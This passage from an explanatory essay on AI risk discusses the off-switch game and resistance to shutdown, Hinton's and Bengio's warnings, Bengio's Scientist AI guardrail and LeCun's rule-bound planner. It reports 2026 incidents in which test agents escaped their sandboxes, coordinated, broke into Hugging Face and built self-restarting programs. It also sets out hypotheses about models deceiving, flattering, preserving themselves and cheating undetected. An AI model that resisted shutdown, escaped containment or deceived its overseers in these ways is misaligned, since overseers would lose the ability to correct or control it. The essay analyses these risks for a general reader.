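| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A very confident machine will therefore accept correction only from someone who is almost never wrong. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a machine that is confident and mistaken would also prevent an adult from switching it off.

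Making the machine as uncertain as possible would not work, because it would not know which actions were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. The game also assigns no penalty for asking. If each question took up 5 points' worth of the person's time, waiting would be worth 3 in the first example, and acting at once would be better.

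### Objections to the model

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised the original paper's mathematics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mainly when little is at stake. The later paper called such assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. This generalised the result without overturning it. It also shows why the pattern of errors matters. In the first example, if the supervisor approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so her supervision adds nothing.

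A more serious difficulty is that the person in the game is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Critics raise a related objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, that a machine has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can about what they want.

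Suppose a machine is 99 percent sure that its action is good, and a supervisor who is right nine times out of ten tells it to stop. She would wrongly tell it to stop in 9.9 percent of cases (0.99 × 0.1) and rightly in 0.9 percent (0.01 × 0.9). The machine should therefore still be about 92 percent sure that she is wrong (9.9 ÷ 10.8). Going ahead is then worth 7.5 on average, while stopping is worth 0.

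Russell's side can reply that overruling her would be right if the machine's 99 percent confidence were justified, just as it is right to overrule the toddler. But an off switch is most useful when that confidence is unjustified. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programmer's mistake in the machine's model of human values can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Russell acknowledges that his guarantees depend on assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs. If those beliefs rule out something people value, the machine will never learn to care about it, whatever evidence it sees.

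So the remedy does not fully solve the original problem. Designers who cannot write down the right objective must instead write down a suitable range of possible objectives. That is probably easier, because a broad range can include the right objective even if nobody knows which one it is, but designers could still make a disastrous omission.

The game also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may then do better to avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, she might see an alarming reading when the machine has data showing that the sensor is faulty. It would be sensible for her to switch the machine off, even though it would serve her better by continuing. Superintelligent systems would presumably have a lot of information that their supervisors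 lacked, so this gap would be normal.

Russell lists many open problems with learning from behaviour. A machine that assumed people always act sensibly might infer from a lost chess game that the player wanted to lose. People's wishes conflict, and some people wish others harm. Wishes also change, so the machine has to decide whether to serve the person of 2022 or of 2035, and changing what people want might be easier than providing it. In 2015 he suggested that machines could lean towards doing nothing where values conflict, though he admitted this might be difficult. In his slides, he gave two reasons for hope: there is a vast amount of evidence about human behaviour, and even fairly simple robots will need to understand human values, so people can start learning how to build in that understanding before the stakes become extreme.

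Russell's argument also has a gap when applied to how companies now build AI. He blames the objective that people specify, but a neural network can learn to pursue something other than its training objective. An engineer who wanted an uncertain, deferential machine might write a good training objective and still get a confident machine. The off-switch game describes how an uncertain, deferential machine should reason, but it is much less help in training one.

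### Where his optimism stops

Russell remains optimistic that the technical problem has a solution. In 2019 he called the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable". In August 2026, Air Mail's *The View from Here* said he had believed since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change of approach would bring the most benefit and reduce the risk. The idea may be straightforward, but the work would not be, since he has said that researchers would need to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and other parts of the field without assuming a known objective.

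His interview with The Information in October 2026 sounded gloomier. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that perfect alignment is unattainable and that he regretted having introduced the term in 2014. These remarks depart less from his earlier position than they seem to, because he was rejecting the idea of a machine that knows exactly what people want, and his remedy has always assumed that no machine will. Even in 2015, when he spoke of AI "provably aligned" with human values, he expected that it would not grasp some of them.

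He is much less hopeful about getting everyone to use a safe design. In 2022 he thought that economic incentives would favour strict standards, because one company's failure would damage a whole industry, but he was "less sanguine" about enforcing them. Someone who wanted to take over the world could remove the safeguards, and the world had a poor record of controlling malicious software. He also feared that people would gradually let machines run everything and lose the ability to do it themselves. Machines that respected human wishes might not prevent this, because people might want that much help.

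Those worries have become more urgent. In June 2026 he said that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). In the October interview he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft. Certification might slow development just as much, but the delay would last until a company could show that its model was safe.

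Russell had written in his slides that "the goal is not to stop AI research", and certification is compatible with that. But certification would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In November he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. He still wanted machines to be uncertain about their goals, and to put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's when they lacked information. But a user who can modify the model can remove those features too. Russell therefore suggested that manufacturers build a permanent security lock into the chips that run AI, though chips already in use would not have one.

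## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Stuart Russell has been asking since the 1990s what happens if AI succeeds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took up the question in earnest only in 2023, after spending their careers advancing AI. They are founders of deep learning, the form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks and underlies nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Hinton was among the researchers who introduced backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that training can correct it. Around 2000, Bengio built a language model that represented words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. People who argue that AI is dangerous now cite Hinton and Bengio more than any other scientists. Yann LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, has never shared their fears.

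### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had also believed that superintelligence might take up to a century (University of Oxford, 2024). Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Hinton had what Noema called an "epiphany". He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to it (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

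Hinton announced in early May 2023, at the age of 75, that he was leaving Google. Fortune reported that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns, but *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google* (2023), a blog post, also quotes him giving other reasons. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, but he also said he was "getting too old to do technical work" and found it annoying that he was no longer as good at it. He told a conference that week that he didn't think Google had done anything wrong. His departure is good evidence that he wanted to speak freely, but weaker evidence that he sacrificed a great deal to do so, since he might have retired soon anyway.

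Hinton had changed his mind about how capable machines would become, and how soon. His reason for fearing such machines was an older idea, instrumental convergence, which the research agenda accompanying the 2015 letter had already described. He said that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". He added that a system which had learned manipulation from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" could get people to act for it, so preventing it from acting directly would not be enough.

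### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton adds an explanation of why digital systems might overtake brains. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights. A company can train many identical copies of a network, each on different text, and then average their weights to combine what the copies have learned.

Suppose four copies of a model start with a particular weight at 0.50, and training on different texts changes it to 0.52, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.54. All four copies then switch to the average, 0.525, and do the same for billions of other weights. Each copy has trained on only a quarter of the text, but its weights are now also affected by what the other copies trained on.

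People cannot share what they learn by averaging their connection strengths, as digital systems can. No two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one would be meaningless in another, and a physicist has to pass on quantum mechanics through what Hinton called "a long, painful process" of explanation. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, he said that averaging makes digital systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He thought this was one reason large chatbots have thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

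The method only works because digital computers are exact, so the same weights produce the same behaviour on any machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) described an alternative that imitates biology. Analog hardware could exploit the quirks of each chip, much as a brain uses its own particular cells. It would need far less energy than digital hardware, but what one chip learned would be of little direct use to another. Digital models can outlive the machines they run on, which is why Hinton calls them immortal.

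This argument draws on Hinton's expertise, and other engineers can check it. It explains why models with far fewer connections than a brain can hold far more knowledge, which had surprised him. But it explains breadth of knowledge better than it explains the ability to outwit people, and it has no bearing on what a system will try to do. Hinton's remark that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" also holds only for copies whose weights somebody combines, so two copies that have only talked to different customers do not learn anything from each other's conversations.

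Hinton also expects some of AI's benefits to come from pooled learning. He compared AI to a doctor who had seen 100 million patients and would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. In 2023 he said the benefits in fields like medicine were one reason it would be hard to stop developing AI. He thought stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing.

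### The odds he has given

Hinton was at first reluctant to put a number on the danger. When CBS News asked him in March 2023 about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say", according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He later estimated the chance at 10 to 20 percent in the coming decades. Constantin (2026) repeated that figure in October in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

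Hinton gave his most widely reported answer on the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton about this estimate. According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he said that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable and that 1 percent would be a silly answer, but that nobody really knew how to make a good estimate.

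Journalists made this answer sound firmer than it was. 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, reported the exchange fairly in the body of the article, but the summary at the top states that Hinton believes the risk exceeds 10 percent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, wrote that leading pioneers had "backed" Coxon. Hinton did back the warning, but he was much less committed to the number.

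Hinton can consistently rule out 1 percent even if nobody can estimate the risk. Anyone who gives that figure is claiming that people will almost certainly keep control of something they have never dealt with before, and he sees no evidence for such confidence. The same reasoning counts against being 99 percent sure of disaster. It leaves a wide range of possible figures in between, including 10 percent.

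His two estimates also don't fit together well. If the risk were 10 percent in each of the next three decades, the total would be about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), which is above his range of 10 to 20. He could reconcile them by arguing that most of the danger comes early, because people who survive the first superintelligent systems will probably have learned to control them. More likely, he uses round numbers to mean that the risk is serious. His timeline has clearly shortened. He told Newsnight that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

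In September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's predictions: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions". He called the 10 to 20 percent figure "not grounded on science" and, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, found predictions of doom "hurtful". Huang is right that the figure is not a scientific measurement, and Hinton does not claim it is. But Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and a confident forecast of safety would be no better grounded.

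Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison gives a good reason to inspect the bus but an incomplete reason to cancel the journey. Someone with a dying relative might still board if the bus were the only way to reach a hospital, and Hinton himself expects AI to improve medicine. Crash records also help bus companies estimate the risk, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

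By November Hinton was less sure that the benefits would be worth it. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported his view that people might turn out to have been better off without AI. He also warned that AI could cause a major incident in 2026 or 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out power grids or the financial system. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported a similar warning later that month. Michael Littman, one of the reassuring experts of 2015, had worried about these same systems. This warning is more useful than odds of extinction for judging Hinton's forecasting, because everyone will know by the end of 2027 whether such an incident has happened.

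### A mother and her baby

In 2023 Hinton said that he wished he had a "nice, simple solution" but did not. Two years later he proposed at least the outline of one, which was for companies to give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", he said, according to Entrepreneur. A baby controls much of what its mother does because she cares about it, and Hinton said this was the only model he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

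He admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct. He thinks systems lack it now because "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", as Ma quoted him in September 2026. He told the BBC that month that a hostile AI would have countless ways to kill people, so developers must find out how to make one that does not want to.

Hinton's proposal would change which problem researchers work on. Russell's machine in the off-switch game accepts correction because it is uncertain what people want. Hinton's maternal AI would protect people even after learning everything about them, so the problem of fully updated deference would matter less. But a mother takes scissors away from her baby, and a maternal AI might similarly stop people from using its off switch if it thought they were making a mistake. Designers would also still have to specify what counts as caring for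 someone, so the difficulty of stating objectives would remain.

Hinton also finds some hope in politics. Governments disagree about most uses of AI, but none wants machines to replace people, so he expects them to cooperate on preventing that. He told Newsnight that the question was whether they would do it in time.

### Bengio's account of himself

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, has criticised his own earlier judgement. In October 2026 he published an open letter to AI researchers in the magazine Transformer, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. He wrote that for a long time he had minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", he wrote. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk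 was remote and that other people would fix it in time.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, convinced Bengio that the field was much closer than he had assumed to very capable systems that nobody knew how to control. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled playing with things that would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. He also thought of his children and grandchildren, and found it unbearable to leave their future to chance.

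In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio (May 2023) described ways AI might escape control, hoping to encourage both technical research and social reform. He later chaired the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition came out in early 2025. He has to agree the report's contents with a large group of experts, so readers can trust it, unlike his essays, without trusting his personal estimates. When the 2026 edition appeared, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*. Leading models had begun to show early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is the ability to recognise, for example, that they are being tested, and methods of reducing the risks were not keeping up.

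In his open letter, he asks safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. He concedes that they have information and resources there that outsiders lack, but he thinks the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. This advice is in tension with what he said a month earlier, when Coxon resigned, that scientists inside the companies often see risks months before the public does and that society needs to hear from them. If the most worried people all left, their warnings would soon be out of date.

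### Why AI agents misbehave

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Nichols (2026) reports that similar disclosures followed and describes an open letter about containment that Hinton and Bengio signed. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio proposed an explanation for this behaviour based on how companies train their models.

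A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. Because the writers were pursuing goals, the patterns it learns include those goals. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers, completing tasks with software tools, and giving answers that human raters approve of (or that another AI system predicts they would approve of). After training ends, the model continues to behave as if it were still being rewarded.

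Bengio thinks several kinds of misbehaviour follow from this. Models learn to flatter their raters, as Russell also argues. Instrumental convergence may lead a model to preserve itself even though nobody gave it that goal, and the many human stories about survival may strengthen the tendency. Agents with overlapping goals do better if they communicate, so they may start to coordinate. When Bengio writes that a system "tries" to do something, he uses the word as people do when they say a plant tries to reach sunlight, and his argument does not require the system to have any experience or conscious intention.

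He expects the problem to get worse because larger models with more training are better at finding whatever actions earn the reward. Companies that try to fix it may also mislead themselves. According to 董's report, Bengio warned that they may be covering up misalignment by rewarding and selecting the AIs that cheat without getting caught.

Suppose, for example, that a company has 100 versions of a model, 20 of which cheat. Its tests catch 15 of those, and it discards them. The testing has helped, because only five of the remaining 85 versions cheat, which is about 6 percent, down from 20 percent. But the tests cannot detect those five, so running the same tests again will make the company look perfectly safe.

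Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, and the incidents alone cannot confirm them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed weak security around the models rather than any drive towards autonomy. Both could be right, since poor security could explain how the agents got out and training could explain why they tried. But only Bengio's explanation implies that agents will still try to get around security after companies improve it.

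His explanation also helps fill the gap in Russell's account of the danger, since much of what Bengio describes arises without anyone stating an objective.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop an alternative. He said its research would "help to unlock the immense potential of AI" while reducing dangers ranging from biased algorithms to loss of human control (Fortune, 2025). Its main project, Scientist AI, is based on the idea that an AI system can understand the world without having goals of its own.

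The system would form several possible explanations of what it has observed and give each one a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. To answer a question, it would work out the answer under each explanation and combine the results, giving more weight to the more likely explanations. It would then report a probability instead of a definite answer. Bengio told The Guardian that it would have a "sense of humility" about its answers. Training would reward it only for accuracy, not for how people react, so it should have no reason to flatter or deceive them.

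Scientist AI would take no actions itself, but it could supervise AI agents. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed using it as a guardrail that would estimate the chance of an agent's action causing serious harm before the agent acted, and block the action if that chance was too high.

Suppose an agent managing a hospital's computers proposes to delete some old files to save space. Scientist AI considers two explanations of what the files are:

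| Explanation | Probability | Chance of serious harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The files are spare copies | 90% | 1% |
| The files are the only copy of some patients' records | 10% | 95% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.104, or about 10 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely explanation would have put the risk at 1 percent and allowed the deletion, which is why Bengio wants the machine to include several explanations in its estimate.

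Now suppose someone finds a log entry that mentions a second copy. Such an entry would appear 99 percent of the time if the files were spare copies, and 1 percent of the time, by mistake, if they were not. The probability that these are the only records falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the chance of harm falls to about 1.1 percent, so the guardrail would allow the deletion.

The example also shows how demanding the job would be. An agent that took 100 separate actions, each with a 1.1 percent chance of serious harm, would have about a 67 percent chance of causing it at least once. The limit for an irreversible catastrophe would have to be tiny, so the system would need to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk in situations that may never have occurred before.

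The objection Bengio hears most is that Scientist AI will come too late. He discussed it in May 2026 on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. His interviewer, Wiblin, said critics think the design might be less solid in practice. They also argue that the leading companies' models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that a safe rival may arrive too late to matter. A system that only answers questions also seems a poor competitor for agents that do people's work.

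Bengio answers that a guardrail can work alongside the companies' agents without replacing them. He has also extended the design, and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In October he wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to the work and that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more. He wants the leading companies to slow down in the meantime, and he calls it absurd for them to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. He does not insist that his approach is the only one worth trying.

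These answers address the complaint about usefulness better than the one about time. A guardrail must be capable enough to recognize the harm in an agent's plan, so it cannot fall far behind the agents it supervises, and keeping up is expensive. Bengio is seeking billions in funding, which suggests he knows this. Turning the predictor into an agent would make it more competitive, but it would also bring back the pursuit of goals that he blames for the danger, and its safety would depend entirely on accurate predictions. The public funding shows that two governments think the idea is worth testing, but it is not yet evidence that the idea works.

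Even so, Bengio wrote in an October letter that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. Like Russell, he is optimistic about the technical problem but gloomy about the AI companies. He also wondered in the letter whether the world would have been better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the early warnings.

### What kind of expertise counts

People tend to believe those who speak against their own interest, as Hinton and Bengio did when they warned that their life's work may be dangerous. According to Noema, Hinton has expressed regret over much of his work, and Fortune reported that Bengio feels guilt for helping to invent deep learning. Neither man needed the attention, since both had already won the highest prize in their field. Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded for his work on neural networks, brought his warnings a larger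 audience, but the committee was not endorsing them.

This consideration was strongest in 2023 and has weakened since. Bengio now leads an organisation whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously, and Hinton is better known to the public for his warnings than he ever was for backpropagation. In Bengio's own account of motivated reasoning, people come to believe what their work requires, and that can happen to someone who works on safety too. None of this shows that either man is wrong, and both reached their views before these interests existed.

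Hinton and Bengio should not be counted as two independent witnesses. They are long-standing colleagues in the same small research community, and they changed their minds within months of each other after seeing much the same chatbots. If those chatbots led one of them to misjudge how close superintelligence was, the other could easily have made the same mistake. LeCun saw the same chatbots and drew a different conclusion.

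Hinton and Bengio have the most authority when they explain how neural networks learn. Hinton's argument about pooled weights and Bengio's about rewards are both of this kind, and other researchers can test them. The chance of human extinction depends on much else, including how governments react, how well companies guard their systems, and whether people notice problems in time, and expertise in neural networks is little help in judging these.

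Their records as forecasters are mixed. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. He also expected superintelligence to take up to a century, and now thinks it will arrive much sooner. Bengio says that he too underestimated the pace of progress. Having misjudged their own field this badly, both may do so again, and progress could be either faster or slower than they now expect. But in 2023, when many people thought the idea was science fiction, both warned of AI systems that would pursue goals nobody had given them. The incidents of 2026 support that warning, though not their warnings about extinction.

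The case for safety research holds even if Hinton and Bengio are bad at estimating probabilities. Bengio said on the podcast that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him, so he would want the research whether the true figure was 1 percent or 20. He went further in his October letter, where he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would also rule out Scientist AI, since nobody can be certain that a very capable predictor is harmless.

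## Yann LeCun and others who think the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun believes the technology behind the chatbots that alarmed Hinton and Bengio will never reach human-level intelligence. He is as well qualified to judge as they are. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, an image-recognition design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use, and he shared the Turing Award with them. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

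Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni have also called such fears overblown, partly for other reasons. A newer group around the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expects AI to transform society, but more slowly than the AI companies predict. These critics mainly object to forecasts of extinction and to the pauses and bans that people propose in response. None of them objects to making AI systems reliable.

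### From precautions to "zero concerns"

In 2015 LeCun signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and said that an AI uprising was very unlikely but that people should still design precautionary measures. Slate Star Codex quotes his 2013 complaint that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades" and his description of the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

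LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Decoder noted that his employer, Meta, was also missing. Not signing would not by itself show that he had changed his mind, because the 2015 letter asked for research while the 2023 statement made a claim about extinction. But he wrote on Twitter at the time that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, and that it was premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as intelligent as a dog. In 2015 he had thought the danger was remote but wanted precautions anyway, and by 2023 he was treating its remoteness as a reason to wait, as Ng had all along.

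LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that the company is based in Paris and builds "world models" for industry. A world model is an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

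Both jobs have given him a stake in the argument. Meta let anyone download its leading models, so strict controls on powerful models would have hurt the company, and AMI Labs needs investors to believe that its rivals are taking the wrong approach. His stake is worth taking into account, as is Bengio's need to raise money for LawZero.

### Why he thinks language models will fall short

LeCun accepts that language models are useful and good at handling sequences of symbols. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a talk in which he argued that these models will still not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

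In his lectures, LeCun makes a rough comparison between the visual data a young child receives and the text used to train a large language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes about 115 trillion bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million), which is comparable to the model's training text, an amount that would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read.

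The comparison helps explain why chatbots pass exams while robots struggle to clear a table. It is less convincing as evidence of a limit on what a system can learn from text. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the 115 trillion bytes are redundant, and people don't learn subjects like quantum mechanics by looking at their surroundings.

In 2023 LeCun also argued forcefully that long answers from language models were bound to go wrong and that only a different design would fix this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He reasoned that if each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent and 500 tokens, that chance is about 0.7 percent.

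The algebra is correct, but models can recover from mistakes by checking their work, detecting contradictions and trying again. If a model corrected 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate would fall to 0.01 percent and the chance of a correct answer would rise to about 95 percent.

Recent progress contradicts the argument that AI built on language models goes wrong in any long chain of reasoning. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

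LeCun's doubts about how well such models understand the physical world have held up better. In October he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they say a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes the study.

Even if he is right about that, it is a poor reason for calm, because an AI system doesn't need to understand how objects fall to break into a computer network. LeCun is also spending a billion dollars on removing the limitation he describes. If he succeeds, machines will be able to plan in the physical world too, and he would need his other arguments to justify his confidence.

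### Would an intelligent machine want power?

One of those arguments is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American. They argued that people compete for status because they belong to a social species in which status helped their ancestors reproduce. AI did not evolve this way, so it would lack that drive unless somebody built it in. LeCun often gives the example of orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and have no interest in dominating others.

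This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but few of the worried researchers base their case on machines wanting power. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already argued that the concern was harm as a side effect of some other goal. Russell made this point to LeCun in a 2019 online debate, using his example of a robot that protects itself because it cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off. LeCun answered that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more if it misbehaved.

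LeCun's reply comes close to conceding Russell's point about machines. He agrees that a badly chosen goal could make a machine resist being switched off, but he trusts designers more than Russell does to see this coming. Yet in 2026 he told Fortune that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right about the labs, much of the world's powerful AI is in the hands of the kind of careless designers he thought it would be foolish to expect.

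### A planner with built-in limits

LeCun's design is meant to make such mistakes less likely. He set it out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later called the approach objective-driven AI. The system first estimates the state of its surroundings. Its world model then predicts the results of each sequence of actions it might take. Another component scores each prediction by adding up penalties for failing at the task and for breaking rules the designers have fixed. The system looks for the sequence with the lowest total penalty, carries out the first steps, checks the result and plans again. Training can improve its predictions but cannot change the rules.

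The world model ignores most details. In a lecture reported in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), LeCun dismissed the idea of predicting every pixel. A self-driving car needs to predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds, but it can ignore how each leaf on a nearby tree will move.

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a box by a direct route, which takes 30 seconds and passes very close to a worker, or by a detour, which takes 45 seconds. The robot chooses the route with the lower total penalty. If the penalty is one point for each second and ten for passing too close, the direct route totals 40 points and the detour 45, so the robot passes close to the worker. If the designers raise the penalty for passing too close to 100, the direct route totals 130 and the robot takes the detour. They could also forbid close passes altogether, however much time they would save.

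LeCun's planner would apply its rules to every plan, whatever the user typed. This is an advantage over chatbots, because training only makes them likely to refuse dangerous requests, and a clever user can sometimes get them to comply.

But the rules work only if the world model is accurate. If it predicts that the worker will stand still and he steps backwards, the robot may hit him while obeying every rule. The designers also have to think of the rules in advance, the difficulty behind Russell's story of the robot that cooks the cat. Distance is easy to measure, but it is very hard to write a formula for "do not deceive the owner." And because a powerful planner searches through many plans for the one that scores best, it will tend to find harmful plans whose harm the world model fails to predict or the rules fail to cover.

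These are standard problems in AI safety research, and the guardrails are an attempt to solve some of them, so this part of LeCun's work is safety research by any ordinary definition. The definition in Grace's surveys covers only research aimed mainly at reducing risk. It would exclude most of the programme, because AMI Labs mainly wants to make AI more capable. The design also has much in common with Bengio's Scientist AI, which would likewise predict an action's consequences and block it if they looked too harmful.

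LeCun and Bengio differ more over timing. LeCun has compared AI with jet aircraft, which nobody could have made safe before inventing the jet engine, and which engineers improved over decades of use. The comparison is encouraging about ordinary failures but offers little guidance about a first failure that people could not reverse. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, regulators could ground a faulty model, and society survived each accident and could learn from it.

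### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 gave both sides something to argue over. In July OpenAI tested agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to finish. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately left each other more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up tasks. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face and built programs that restarted when deleted.

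LeCun has "zero concerns" about this. He told Fortune that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI.

Reporting in The Batch, a newsletter that Ng publishes, partly supports LeCun. Hugging Face analysed 17,600 of the agents' actions and traced most of them to faulty test setups and monitoring. OpenAI said that monitors it already had would have flagged the break-in more than a day ahead, but it had not used them on these tests. But the newsletter also reports that the agents recognised the break-in as out of bounds and unethical and carried it out anyway. Nobody had asked them to attack another company. If LeCun means that the agents were pursuing the goal their training had rewarded, he is right, but that is the fault Wiener described in his bottle factory example,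 where a machine pursues the goal it was given rather than what its owner wants.

He also called the incidents "totally preventable", which is probably true but only partly reassuring, because ordinary engineering protects people only if companies use it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a complaint by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

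### Ng's one in ten million

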